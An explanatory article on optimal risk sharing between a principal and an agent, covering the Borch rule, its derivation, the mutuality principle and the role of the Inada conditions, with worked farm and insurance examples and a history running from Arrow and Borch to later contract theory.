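# Optimal risk-sharing contracts: the Borch rule, the Inada conditions and fixed pay from a risk-neutral principal

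## Dividing an uncertain payoff between two parties

In economic theory, optimal risk sharing concerns people who must agree on how to divide a sum of money before they know how large it will be. A farm owner, for example, hires a worker in spring without knowing what the harvest will sell for. The owner can promise a fixed wage and keep the rest, give the worker half of the proceeds, or take a fixed rent and leave all the risk to the worker. An insurer and a client have a similar choice when they decide how much of a possible fire loss the client will bear. Such arrangements may give each side the same average income and still differ greatly in who bears the risk.

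The best way to divide an uncertain payoff depends on how strongly each party dislikes risk. Under the Borch rule, named after the Norwegian insurance economist Karl Borch, an optimal contract keeps the ratio of the two parties' marginal utilities (the value to each of one more unit of money) the same in every outcome.

The *principal* owns the payoff and offers the contract, and the *agent* receives pay under it. On the farm, the owner is the principal and the worker is the agent. The uncertain payoff is the *outcome*, x. A *contract*, or sharing rule, is a function w(x) that gives the agent's payment for each outcome, and the principal keeps x − w(x). A fixed wage of 50 is w(x) = 50, a half share is w(x) = x/2, and a fixed rent of 50 is w(x) = x − 50.

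### Utility and attitudes to risk

Suppose the harvest brings in 200 in a good year and 72 in a bad one, with equal probability, and the worker takes half. The worker's pay is then 100 or 36, which averages 68. Economists assume that the worker ranks contracts by *expected utility* rather than by average pay. A utility function U assigns a number to each amount of money, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If U(w) = √w, the two payments have utilities of 10 and 6, and the expected utility of the half share is 8. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, since 5 + 3√w would lead to the same choices as √w. Borch, in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* (1960), suggested reading a utility function as a rule for finding the sure payment equivalent to a given risk.

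That sure payment is the *certainty equivalent*. For the half share it is 64, because √64 = 8, so the worker would give up 4 of the average 68 for certainty. This is because √w is *strictly concave*, meaning its slope falls as w rises, so the utility of an average exceeds the average of the utilities (√68 is about 8.25, against 8). Arrow (1964), in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, equated concavity with risk aversion because a person with a concave utility function never prefers an even gamble to the arithmetic mean of its two prizes.

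The slope is the *marginal utility*, U′(w), here 1/(2√w). One more unit of money adds about 0.083 to the worker's utility when pay is 36, but only 0.05 when pay is 100. Moving a unit of pay from the good year to the bad year therefore raises the worker's expected utility, and most of the theory follows from this.

The principal also has a utility function, G, over the amount kept. For a *risk-neutral* principal, G is linear, such as G(z) = z. Marginal utility is then 1 at every amount, so half of the harvest is worth exactly its average, 68. A large estate or an insurer with thousands of small policies may be close to risk-neutral.

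A contract is *Pareto optimal* if no other contract makes one party better off without making the other worse off. When the owner is risk-neutral and the worker has U(w) = √w, the half share fails the test:

| Contract | Worker's pay, good year | Worker's pay, bad year | Worker's expected utility | Owner's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the harvest | 100 | 36 | 8 | 68 |
| Fixed wage of 64 | 64 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
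| Fixed wage of 66 | 66 | 66 | 8.12 | 70 |

A fixed wage of 64 leaves the worker as well off as under the half share and gives the owner 4 more on average. A fixed wage of 66 makes both better off. But if the owner also had a square-root utility function, no contract could improve on the half share. In each outcome the sum √(x − w) + √w is largest at w = x/2, and a contract that helped one party without hurting the other would have to raise the expected sum above that maximum. Whether a contract divides risk well therefore depends on both parties' attitudes to risk as well as on its terms.

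### The contracting problem

The principal's problem is to choose the function w(x) so as to

maximise E[G(x − w(x))]

subject to E[U(w(x))] ≥ Ū.

E stands for expected value. The second line is the *participation constraint*, and Ū is the *reservation utility*, the lowest expected utility at which the agent will accept the contract. Ū may reflect a job on another farm or the result of earlier bargaining. With Ū = 8 and a risk-neutral owner, the fixed wage of 64 in the table solves the problem.

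The principal here makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the standard model described in Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993). The principal's apparent advantage matters less than one might think, because a higher Ū gives the agent a better deal, and varying Ū gives the Pareto optimal contracts. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) reached the same family of contracts by supposing that the two parties cooperate to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, E[G(x − w(x)) + λU(w(x))], where λ is the weight on the agent. According to *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*, the set of Pareto optimal allocations for a group of m people has m − 1 dimensions, so two parties have a single number to bargain over.

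One strong assumption in this form of the problem is that principal and agent share the same beliefs about the probability of each outcome. If they didn't, they would want to bet as well as share risk. An owner who thought a good year 80% likely and a worker who thought it 20% likely could both expect to gain from a wager on the weather, even if neither had a crop. Buhlmann and Jewell, in *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, list shared information first among their assumptions for insurers. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, thought the assumption reasonable for reinsurance, in which insurance companies insure one another, because the companies deal in utmost good faith and hide nothing. The assumption is less plausible for an owner who has farmed the same land for thirty years and a worker who arrived last week.

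Both parties must also be able to observe the outcome, and a court must be able to confirm it (Stole calls such an outcome "verifiable"). For example, a half share is of little use to a worker who cannot find out or prove what the harvest sold for.

Finally, the principal can dictate the agent's effort. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), wrote the agent's utility as U(w) − V(a), where V(a) is the burden of taking action a. If the principal can see the action, a "forcing contract" that penalises every other action secures the effort the principal wants, and V(a) becomes a constant. Suppose the work reduces the agent's utility by 1 and staying at home is worth 7. The wage must then supply an expected utility of 8, and the only remaining problem is how to share the risk. Economists call the solution the *first best*. If the principal cannot see the effort, pay must also motivate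 the agent, and the best contract is called the *second best*.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Economists may call a contract deterministic in either of two senses. In the strong sense, pay is the same in every outcome, like the fixed wage of 64. In the weak sense, pay may vary with the outcome, but the contract adds no further randomness. The half share is deterministic only in the weak sense, because the worker does not know in spring what the pay will be, but anyone who knows the sale price of the harvest can calculate it.

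A contract can fail even the weak test. Suppose the owner pays 100 in a good year and, in a bad year, tosses a coin to decide whether to pay 16 or 64. The coin toss gives the worker an expected utility of 6 (the average of 4 and 8), the same as a certain payment of 36, but costs the owner 40 on average. A risk-neutral or risk-averse owner would therefore do better to pay a fixed 36 in the bad year.

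Both ideas appear in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). In its model the principal is risk-neutral and the first best is a fixed wage, which is determinism in the strong sense. Holmström also argues separately against randomising pay once the outcome is known, because the principal can remove the lottery, leave the agent's utility unchanged and pay less. This argument applies to contracts in which pay varies with the outcome, so it does not establish a fixed wage. He adds that randomisation may be worthwhile if the agent's utility does not separate into a part for money and a part for effort.

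### Where the rule came from

Kenneth Arrow presented a paper on the allocation of risk at a colloquium in Paris in May 1952, and it was published in French in 1953 and in English in 1964. In it, he imagined securities that each pay one unit of money if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Any sharing rule is a bundle of these securities. The farm worker with a half share in effect holds 100 securities that pay in a good year and 36 that pay in a bad one.

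Arrow proved that competitive markets in these securities, together with ordinary markets for goods, can bring about any optimal allocation of risk, provided that the utility functions have the right curvature. With 10 states and 100 goods, this arrangement needs 110 markets, compared with 1,000 if every good had a separate market in every state. Arrow first held that the result was guaranteed only if people are risk-averse. In a note to the English version, he called that part of the analysis misleading, because later work had shown that a market with many small consumers can reach equilibrium without risk aversion. That later result depends on large numbers of consumers, so concavity remains a working assumption for a contract between one owner and one worker.

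Borch, who trained as an actuary, came to the subject from insurance practice. He spent twelve years with international organisations before taking up a research post in Bergen in 1959, at the age of 40. According to *Karl H. Borch*, a biography from NHH, the business school that hired him, he had almost complete freedom as long as his work was relevant to insurance, and he set out to build an economic theory of the field. The first papers appeared within a year.

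In *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, two companies hold funds against claims that neither can control. A treaty states how much of the combined claims the first company pays, and the second pays the rest. Borch found that the Pareto optimal treaties are those that keep the ratio of the companies' marginal utilities at a constant, k. This k is the λ of the problem above if the second company is the principal and w is what the first has left after claims. It follows that each company's payment under an optimal treaty depends only on the total claims, not on which portfolio they arose in, and that the form of the treaty depends only on the two utility functions. The probabilities of large and small claims matter only when the companies negotiate over k.

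*Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) extended the analysis to a market of many companies and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Arrow's. If every company takes the price of risk as given and maximises its own utility, the market will not in general reach a Pareto optimum, and the companies have to negotiate. By 1985 Borch was using a different model, in which the market prices every possible portfolio and the competitive equilibrium does satisfy his condition. He described this model as essentially a special case of Arrow's. He also wrote that he had proved the condition explicitly in 1962 but that it "is really contained in earlier work by Arrow".

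The remark is generous and fair. Arrow's paper does not write out the equality of ratios, but it treats a claim on each state as a commodity. If the parties share the same beliefs, the textbook condition for dividing commodities efficiently then yields the rule in a line or two. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) still treats the two settings as equivalent. Borch added the explicit formula and a real industry in which people sign such contracts.

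Robert Wilson's *On the Theory of Syndicates* (1968) extended the approach to any group that takes a risky decision together and shares the result. He looked for the conditions under which optimal sharing also leads all members to prefer the same gamble. For example, if the farm's owner and worker both have square-root utility and split the harvest x equally, each ranks every planting plan by the expected value of √(x/2), so they never disagree. Linear sharing rules like this one are central to Wilson's theory. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected his main result by showing that when members hold different beliefs, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

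In the 1970s economists brought the rule into agency theory, which was mainly concerned with agents whose effort the principal cannot see. Ross credited Borch with the condition and used it to define the efficient fee schedules, which he compared with the schedule a principal would choose to motivate an agent. (In his article, G is the agent's utility and U the principal's.) Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, described a fee as both allocating risk and creating incentives. Holmstrom's article of the same year cites Borch's 1962 paper for the result that a contract shares risk optimally only if the ratio of marginal utilities is constant; a ratio that varies with the outcome is a sign that the principal has given up some risk sharing to obtain effort. By the time Stole wrote his lecture notes in the 1990s, the condition was commonly taught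 as the Borch rule.

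## Deriving the rule: equal ratios of marginal utility in every outcome

A small swap of money between two outcomes shows why an optimal contract follows the Borch rule. Suppose the outcome is 100 or 50 with equal probability, and the agent could earn a sure 30 elsewhere. Both parties have logarithmic utility, G(z) = ln z and U(w) = ln w. Marginal utility is 1 divided by the amount of money, so an extra unit is worth twice as much to someone with 20 as to someone with 40.

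Flat pay of 30 is just enough for the agent to accept and leaves the principal with an even chance of 70 or 20. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two prizes. The principal therefore values the contract at √(70 × 20), or about 37.4.

If the agent gives up 1 in the bad outcome in return for 2 more in the good one, pay becomes 32 or 29, and the agent's certainty equivalent rises from 30 to 30.46. The principal keeps 68 or 21, which has a certainty equivalent of 37.79. Both gain, although the principal's average income falls by 0.5.

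The swap works because the two outcomes have different ratios of marginal utility. The ratio G′(x − w)/U′(w) is the utility that the principal gives up to give the agent one more unit of utility in that outcome. Under flat pay it is (1/70)/(1/30), or 0.43, in the good outcome of 100 and (1/20)/(1/30), or 1.5, in the bad outcome of 50. Since the principal gives up less utility for each unit the agent gains in the good outcome, pay should move there from the bad one.

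The same argument works for any two outcomes. Suppose they have probabilities p₁ and p₂, payments w₁ and w₂, and ratios r₁ and r₂, with r₁ smaller than r₂. For a small positive number ε, suppose the first payment rises by ε/(p₁U′(w₁)) and the second falls by ε/(p₂U′(w₂)). The first change raises the agent's expected utility by ε, and the second lowers it by the same amount. The principal loses r₁ε from the first change and gains r₂ε from the second, a net gain of (r₂ − r₁)ε. The errors in these figures are of order ε², so when ε is small the principal can pass on a little of the gain and leave both parties better off. A contract with unequal ratios is therefore not Pareto optimal, provided that both payments are free to move in the required direction, which a minimum wage of 30 would prevent in the example.

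In his 1960 article on two insurance companies, Borch adjusted the whole treaty at once. He added an arbitrary small function to one company's payment, positive for some claims and negative for others, and calculated the effect on each company's expected utility. If the ratio of marginal utilities is a constant k, the product of the two effects is −k times a square. The effects therefore cannot both be positive, so no small adjustment helps both companies. The calculation covers only small adjustments, but concavity of the utility functions rules out large changes that would help both. If the ratio varies over any set of claims with positive probability, some adjustment does help both companies.

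### A separate problem for each outcome

The usual textbook derivation attaches a multiplier λ to the participation constraint. With outcomes xᵢ, probabilities pᵢ and payments wᵢ, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ pᵢ[G(xᵢ − wᵢ) + λU(wᵢ)] − λŪ.

Each payment appears in only one term of the sum. The payment for an outcome of 100 has no effect on the term for an outcome of 50, so the search for the best function w(x) breaks up into a separate search for the best number in each outcome. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ equal to zero gives

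pᵢ[−G′(xᵢ − wᵢ) + λU′(wᵢ)] = 0.

The probability multiplies the whole expression and cancels (as it would not if the parties held different beliefs). What remains is the Borch rule:

G′(x − w) = λU′(w).

According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the equality holds for every x, not just in expectation. The outcomes are still linked, because λ is the same in all of them.

The participation constraint holds with equality, which fixes λ. If the agent's expected utility were above Ū, the principal could cut the payment slightly in every outcome and keep the difference, as the University of Michigan's *Base (Symmetric Information) Model for Contract Theory* points out.

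In the logarithmic example the rule reads w/(x − w) = λ, so the agent receives the same fraction of the outcome whether it is 100 or 50. Call the fraction s. The agent's certainty equivalent is s × √(100 × 50), or 70.71s, and it must equal 30. This gives s = 0.4243, payments of 42.43 and 21.21, and λ = s/(1 − s), or about 0.74. The following contracts all leave the agent exactly as well off as a sure 30:

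| Pay when x = 100 | Pay when x = 50 | Ratio when x = 100 | Ratio when x = 50 | Principal's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 37.4 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| 42.43 | 21.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 40.7 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 40.6 |

As pay shifts towards the good outcome, the two ratios approach each other and the principal gains. In the last row the shift has gone too far. The ratio that was larger is now the smaller one, and moving some pay back towards the bad outcome would help. The optimal contract costs the principal 1.82 more on average than flat pay, because the agent has to be compensated for bearing risk, but the amount the principal keeps varies less, between 57.57 and 28.79 instead of between 70 and 20.

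The multiplier λ also measures how much the principal's expected utility falls per unit increase in Ū. If the agent's alternative improves by 1%, from 30 to 30.3, Ū rises by about 0.01 and the principal's expected utility falls by λ times as much, or about 0.0074.

The probabilities cancel from the rule, but they still affect how much the agent receives. Suppose the good outcome has a probability of 90%. The agent still takes a fixed fraction of the proceeds, but any given fraction is worth more because the good outcome is more likely. A fraction of about 0.32 now gives the agent the same expected utility as the sure 30, so pay falls to 32.15 in the good outcome and 16.08 in the bad one.

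### Why equal ratios are enough

The argument so far shows that an interior optimum has equal ratios. Proving the converse, that a contract with equal ratios is optimal, takes two steps.

First, suppose that for some positive λ the payment w\*(x) maximises G(x − w) + λU(w) in every outcome. Then for any other contract w(x), and for every x,

G(x − w(x)) + λU(w(x)) ≤ G(x − w\*(x)) + λU(w\*(x)).

An inequality that holds in every outcome also holds on average, so w\* maximises E[G(x − w(x)) + λU(w(x))]. No contract that gives the agent at least as much expected utility as w\* can give the principal more, because the weighted sum would then exceed its maximum. For the same reason, no contract can help the agent without hurting the principal. So w\* is Pareto optimal, and it solves the principal's problem when E[U(w\*(x))] = Ū. This step does not use concavity.

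Concavity is needed to show that a payment satisfying G′(x − w\*) = λU′(w\*) really does maximise the sum. A concave function never rises above its tangent line. If pay changes from w\* to w\* + d, therefore,

G(x − w\* − d) ≤ G(x − w\*) − G′(x − w\*)d

U(w\* + d) ≤ U(w\*) + U′(w\*)d.

Multiplying the second line by λ and adding it to the first cancels the two terms in d, because the Borch rule makes G′ equal to λU′. The weighted sum at w\* + d is therefore no larger than at w\*. This holds for d of any size, which closes the gap in Borch's calculation. *Pareto-Optimal Risk Exchanges and Related Decision Problems* (Gerber, 1978) used this tangent argument to prove the result for any number of insurance companies, and showed that the best arrangement for given weights is unique if at most one company is risk-neutral.

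Without concave utility functions, a contract can satisfy the rule even though another contract would make both people better off. Suppose the principal and the agent both enjoy risk, each with a utility equal to the square of the money received, and the outcome is 100 or 90 with equal probability. An equal split satisfies the rule with λ = 1 and gives each an expected utility of 2,262.5. If the agent instead takes everything when the outcome is 100 and the principal takes everything when it is 90, their expected utilities are 5,000 and 4,050. Current statements of the rule therefore specify risk aversion. *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026), for instance, presents constant ratios as necessary and sufficient within expected utility theory with risk-averse agents.

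### Why a weighted sum reaches every Pareto-optimal contract

The proof shows that maximising a weighted sum yields a Pareto-optimal contract. It does not show the converse, that every Pareto-optimal contract maximises some weighted sum, which is false in other settings. Gerber gives the example of three students who take two quizzes. Student A scores 6 and 1, student B scores 3 and 3, and student C scores 1 and 6. All three are Pareto optimal, since none does at least as well as another on both quizzes. But no positive weights on the quizzes give B the highest total. With weights k₁ and k₂, B's total is 3(k₁ + k₂), while the average of A's and C's totals is 3.5(k₁ + k₂), so at least one of them scores higher than B.

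Suppose contract A gives the principal an expected utility of 6 and the agent 1, while contract C gives them 1 and 6. A new contract could pay, in each outcome, the mean of what A and C would pay. Because both utility functions are concave, each party's utility from the mean payment is at least the mean of that party's utilities from the two original payments. The new contract therefore gives each party an expected utility of at least 3.5, so a contract that gave them 3 and 3 could not be Pareto optimal.

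Each contract can be plotted as a point, with the principal's expected utility on one axis and the agent's on the other. Averaging contracts keeps the outer edge of this set from curving inward, so one can draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point with the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives the weights. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* (Aase, 2008) states the result for any number of parties and attributes the weights to the separating hyperplane theorem, the formal version of this step. Some weights may be zero, which means that those parties' interests count for nothing.

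### More than two parties

Nothing in the swap argument depends on there being only two people. Let party i have the utility function uᵢ and receive yᵢ, with the shares adding up to the total, x. If two members of the group had different ratios of marginal utility in two outcomes, they could trade with each other and leave everyone else untouched. An interior allocation among risk-averse parties is therefore Pareto optimal if and only if there are positive weights k₁, …, kₙ such that, in every outcome,

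k₁u₁′(y₁) = k₂u₂′(y₂) = … = kₙuₙ′(yₙ).

For a principal with weight 1 and an agent with weight λ, this condition reduces to the two-party rule. Buhlmann and Jewell state the general condition for n insurance companies and credit a 1968 article by DuMouchel with a proof.

A party's share of the total is not generally proportional to its weight. Aase (2008) works out the case in which every party has marginal utility y⁻ᵃ, with the same positive a. Party i then receives a fraction of the total proportional to kᵢ raised to the power 1/a. Logarithmic utility is the case a = 1, where the fractions are proportional to the weights, as in the 100/50 example. Square-root utility is the case a = ½, apart from a constant factor that makes no difference. If two people have weights of 1 and 4, they divide the total in the ratio 1 to 16 under square-root utility, 1 to 4 under logarithmic utility, and 1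 to 2 when a = 2. The more sharply marginal utility falls, the less a given difference in weights affects the division.

The Borch rule does not determine the weights, so, as *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out, Pareto optimality alone does not determine which sharing rule a group should adopt. In the principal's problem, the agent's outside option determines the weights, but a group of equals needs another basis for agreement.

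### The mutuality principle

Even when each member of a group brings a separate risk, what a member ends up with under an optimal arrangement depends only on the group's total, as in Borch's treaties between two companies. Economists call this the *mutuality principle*. *Risk Sharing with Asymmetric Info* states it for groups with complete information and cites Borch's 1962 paper as the seminal source.

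The proof is by contradiction. If two situations have the same total but some member receives more in the first, that member's marginal utility is lower there. The rule keeps everyone's weighted marginal utilities equal, so every other member's marginal utility must also be lower in the first situation, which means that they receive more too. But then the totals could not be equal. The argument requires all members to be risk-averse, though the conclusion still holds if only one is risk-neutral. If two are risk-neutral, the rule no longer determines how they divide money between themselves. When Borch tried linear utility for both of his companies, the condition determined neither k nor the treaty.

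Two neighbouring farms each bring in 60 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, with equal probability. The harvests are independent and both farmers have logarithmic utility. Alone, each farmer has a certainty equivalent of √(60 × 20), or 34.6. If they pool their proceeds and split them equally, each receives 60 when both harvests succeed, 20 when both fail, and 40 when only one fails, regardless of whose it is. Each farmer's certainty equivalent rises to 37.2.

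*Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate; Existence, Uniqueness and Characterization* (Aase, 1993) describes insurers who hand their entire portfolios to a pool, whose clerk pays out shares of the total according to the optimal rules. Once money is in the pool, its origin is irrelevant. Buhlmann and Jewell report that Borch called this principle "non olet" ("it does not smell"), after the story that the Roman emperor Vespasian defended a tax on urine by remarking that the money had no odour.

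Pooling cannot remove the risk that both harvests fail. Demange draws the same distinction for unemployment insurance. If hidden behaviour is not a concern, optimal sharing insures workers fully against shocks peculiar to them within their sector, and pools the larger shocks that affect employment in the different sectors. Everyone's income still falls when the economy as a whole does badly. In Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), each consumer's consumption is a function of aggregate consumption, called the risk-sharing rule.

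The principle also affects the contract between one owner and one worker. If the worker has a plot of land with an uncertain yield, the total to be divided is the harvest plus that yield. Pay that depends only on the harvest generally will not share the risk optimally, because the worker's need for money varies with the plot's yield.

Real groups rarely share risk as the model describes. *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* describes P&I clubs, mutual insurance associations set up by shipowners, as perhaps the closest to it. Their members share losses almost linearly, and Borch thought this might be optimal for practical purposes because shipowners probably have similar attitudes to risk. He doubted that the ordinary system, in which customers choose from a company's standard policies and companies reinsure one another, would satisfy the rule.

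Companies may also refuse to contribute more than a fixed sum towards the others' losses, a case Gerber studied. A company that has reached its limit receives its own result minus that sum, so its final position depends on its own losses and the mutuality principle fails. The limits still have some appeal, because without them a company could have to pay out all its reserves in a year when its own business went well.

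### When the principal dictates the agent's effort

The cost of the effort, a, that the principal dictates can enter the problem in one of two ways.

With a utility cost, the agent's utility is U(w) − V(a). Because V(a) does not depend on pay, the Borch rule stays the same, but pay must now provide expected utility of Ū + V(a) instead of Ū. In the 100/50 example, suppose the agent would want a sure 35 to do this unpleasant work, compared with 30 for the alternative. V(a) is then ln 35 − ln 30, or about 0.154. The agent's fraction of the outcome rises from 0.424 to 0.495, so pay is 49.50 when the outcome is 100 and 24.75 when it is 50.

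With a money cost, the agent's utility is U(w − κ(a)), where κ(a) is what the effort costs in money, such as travel or tools. The rule becomes

G′(x − w) = λU′(w − κ(a)).

The agent's marginal utility now depends on what is left after the expense. If the expense is 5, the two parties are in effect dividing 95 or 45. The optimal contract reimburses the 5 and gives the agent 45.9% of the remainder, for total pay of 48.59 or 25.65. With either kind of cost, the agent would do the work for a guaranteed 35. But pay varies less under the money cost, since the agent must cover the same expense in a bad year as in a good one.

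The two versions also lead to different rules for choosing effort. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, effort has a utility cost V(a) to the agent and changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The principal should raise effort until the resulting gain in the expected weighted sum, E[G(x − w) + λU(w)], equals λ times the increase in V(a). With pay of 49.50 or 24.75, raising the probability of the good outcome by one percentage point is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.014 to V(a). This threshold depends on both utility functions and on λ.

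*Analysis of the Risk-Sharing Principal-Agent problem through the Reverse-Hölder inequality* (Martin and Réveillac, 2019) assumes that effort a has a money cost κ(a) and that each unit of effort adds one unit to the outcome, whatever else happens. Effort therefore adds a − κ(a) to the amount the principal and agent share in every outcome. Whatever either party's attitude to risk, the principal should choose the effort that maximizes this difference, which is the level at which one more unit of effort would cost one unit of money. If κ(a) = 0.05a², for example, the best effort is 10, at a cost of 5.

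Martin and Réveillac assume exponential utility for both parties, which lets them derive the Borch rule without a Lagrangian. For any given effort, they find an upper bound on the principal's expected utility that depends on the pay contract only through the agent's expected utility. A contract attains the bound exactly when the ratio G′(x − w)/U′(w − κ(a)) is the same in every outcome.

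## How the Inada conditions give one payment for each outcome

For a given outcome x and weight λ, the Borch rule, G′(x − w) = λU′(w), is an equation for the payment w. Without further assumptions, it may have no solution or more than one. Economists usually ensure that it has exactly one by assuming that the parties are risk-averse and that their marginal utilities satisfy the *Inada conditions*. Under these conditions, marginal utility tends to infinity as money falls to its lower limit (often zero) and to zero as money grows without bound.

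To count the solutions, hold the outcome fixed and treat the ratio of marginal utilities as a function of pay:

R(w) = G′(x − w) / U′(w).

A payment satisfies the Borch rule when R(w) = λ. Suppose the outcome is 100, the principal has logarithmic utility, G(z) = ln z, and the agent has square-root utility, U(w) = √w. Then R(w) = 2√w/(100 − w):

| Pay, w | 1 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 81 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
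| R(w) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 19.9 |

The ratio starts near zero and keeps rising, becoming very large as pay approaches 100, so only a payment of 36 satisfies the rule when λ = 0.1875. When the outcome is 50, the ratio is 2√w/(50 − w), and the same λ gives a payment of 12.42.

### Concavity allows at most one solution

A higher payment w leaves the principal with less money and the agent with more. G′(x − w) therefore rises, or stays the same if the principal is risk-neutral, and U′(w) falls, or stays the same if the agent is risk-neutral. If at least one party is strictly risk-averse and the other is not risk-loving, R strictly increases with w, so it can equal λ at no more than one payment.

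When the utility functions have second derivatives, the proportional rate at which R rises is

R′(w)/R(w) = −G″(x − w)/G′(x − w) − U″(w)/U′(w).

Each term on the right is one party's *absolute risk aversion*, which measures how much that party dislikes risk at a given payment. At a payment of 36 in the example, the principal's is 1/64 and the agent's is 1/72. They add up to about 0.03, so one more unit of pay raises the ratio by about 3%.

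The single solution is also the best payment for that outcome, by the earlier tangent argument. The weighted sum G(x − w) + λU(w) rises with pay while R is below λ and falls once R is above it.

If both parties are risk-neutral, R is a constant, so either every payment satisfies the rule or none does.

The problem can be worse if a party enjoys risk, because the Borch rule may then have two solutions, neither of which is the best payment. Suppose the outcome is 28, the agent has square-root utility and the principal's utility is the square of the money kept. Then R(w) = 4(28 − w)√w, which rises and then falls as w increases. If λ = 192, payments of 4 and 16 both satisfy the rule. The weighted sum is 960 at the first and 912 at the second, but about 1,016 if the agent receives all 28.

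### The limits guarantee at least one solution

Concavity alone does not ensure that R equals λ at some payment. Since λ may be any positive number, R must range from zero to infinity over the permitted payments. It must also do so without skipping any values, which follows from the assumptions already made, because if a concave function has a slope everywhere, that slope changes continuously.

The Inada conditions specify marginal utility at the two ends of the payment range. They ensure that a solution exists and that it is an *interior payment*, strictly between its permitted limits, rather than a *corner payment* at one of them. Strict concavity makes the solution unique, with or without the Inada conditions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same conditions to an agent dividing a limited budget of effort among several tasks. Strict concavity again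 makes the best division unique, and the Inada conditions ensure that every task gets some effort, whereas some tasks may get none without them.

The Inada conditions rule out a payment of exactly zero, but an interior payment can still be very small. If both parties have square-root utility, the outcome is 100 and λ is 0.01, the agent receives about 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of the total.

Which limits matter depends on the payments that the contract may specify.

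#### Both parties must keep a positive amount

Here pay w must lie between 0 and x. As w falls to zero, U′(w) tends to infinity while G′(x − w) approaches the finite number G′(x), so R tends to zero. As w rises to x, the principal's remaining money, x − w, falls to zero. G′(x − w) then tends to infinity while U′(w) approaches the finite number U′(x), so R tends to infinity.

This argument uses only the limit of each party's marginal utility at zero. The limits at infinity do not matter, because neither party can receive more than x. For example, the utility function U(w) = √w + w/100 fails the condition at infinity, because marginal utility never falls below 0.01. If an agent with this utility function shares an outcome of 100 with a principal who has logarithmic utility, the Borch rule still has exactly one solution for every positive λ.

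The lower limit does not have to be zero. *In which Financial Markets do Mutual Fund Theorems hold true?* (2007), which is about investment, notes that utility can be defined only for amounts above some finite number a, with the Inada conditions adjusted to match. Suppose the principal needs more than 10 and the agent more than 20, with G(z) = ln(z − 10) and U(w) = ln(w − 20). They can share only outcomes above 30. If the outcome is 100 and λ = 0.75, the agent gets 50, which is the minimum of 20 plus 30 of the 70 left after both minimums are met.

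#### A risk-neutral principal has unlimited funds

A large insurer or landowner may be able to pay more than the outcome by drawing on other money. If the harvest sells for 50, such an owner can still pay a wage of 64. Pay can then be any positive amount, and with G′ = 1 the Borch rule becomes

U′(w) = 1/λ.

This equation has a solution for every λ only if U′ takes every positive value, which requires both of the agent's limits. Without the limit at zero, U′ might never be high enough to solve the equation when λ is low, and without the limit at infinity, it might never be low enough when λ is high.

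*On a Non-Standard Stochastic Control Problem* (2008) states the two limits for utility from consumption and final wealth, and describes the inverse of marginal utility that results. This inverse, I, gives the amount of money at which the person has a given level of marginal utility. It is continuous and strictly decreases from infinity to zero. The optimal payment is therefore w = I(1/λ), which does not depend on the outcome x. For square-root utility, I(y) = 1/(4y²) and the payment is λ²/4, so a weight of 16 gives the wage of 64.

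If the principal is risk-neutral but cannot pay more than x, the ratio cannot rise above 1/U′(x), so there is no interior solution when λ exceeds that value.

#### Payments can be negative

In some contracts the agent may have to pay the principal, as a farm tenant does when the harvest is worth less than the rent. If the contract doesn't bound payments in either direction, the agent's wealth can take any real value. *Stability of the exponential utility maximization problem with respect to preferences* (2012) uses the name "Inada conditions" for the version that covers all real values, in which marginal utility tends to infinity as wealth tends to minus infinity and to zero as wealth tends to plus infinity.

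Exponential utility is the standard example. Let G(z) = −e^(−0.01z) and U(w) = −e^(−0.03w). For an outcome of 100, R(w) = ⅓e^(0.04w − 1), which takes every positive value exactly once. If λ = ⅓, the agent receives 25. If λ = 0.05, the solution is w = −22.43, so the agent pays the principal 22.43.

When w can be any real number, one party can be risk-neutral if the other satisfies both Inada limits. As w tends to minus infinity, U′(w) rises and G′(x − w) falls, though one of them may stay constant. R therefore tends to zero if U′ tends to infinity or G′ tends to zero. As w tends to plus infinity, R grows without bound if G′ tends to infinity or U′ tends to zero.

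Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020) used this fact in *Random horizon principal-agent problem* to solve a first-best problem with a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse principal whose marginal utility has both limits. Their contracts run for a period that may depend on events, and include payments along the way as well as a final one. With a single payment and no discounting, the rule becomes G′(x − w) = λ. The principal keeps the one amount at which marginal utility equals λ, and the agent receives or pays the rest. If G(z) = −e^(−0.01z) and λ = 0.005, the principal keeps 69.3 in every outcome, like a landlord collecting a fixed rent. The agent receives 30.7 when the outcome is 100 and pays 19.3 when it is 50.

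### The resulting rule is smooth

Solving the equation separately for each outcome x gives a payment function w(x) that does not jump as x changes.

Hara (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, considered any number of consumers who divide a total and must each receive a positive amount. Their utility functions are strictly concave and satisfy the Inada conditions. Hara concluded that, for each total and each set of positive weights, exactly one division maximises the weighted sum of utilities.

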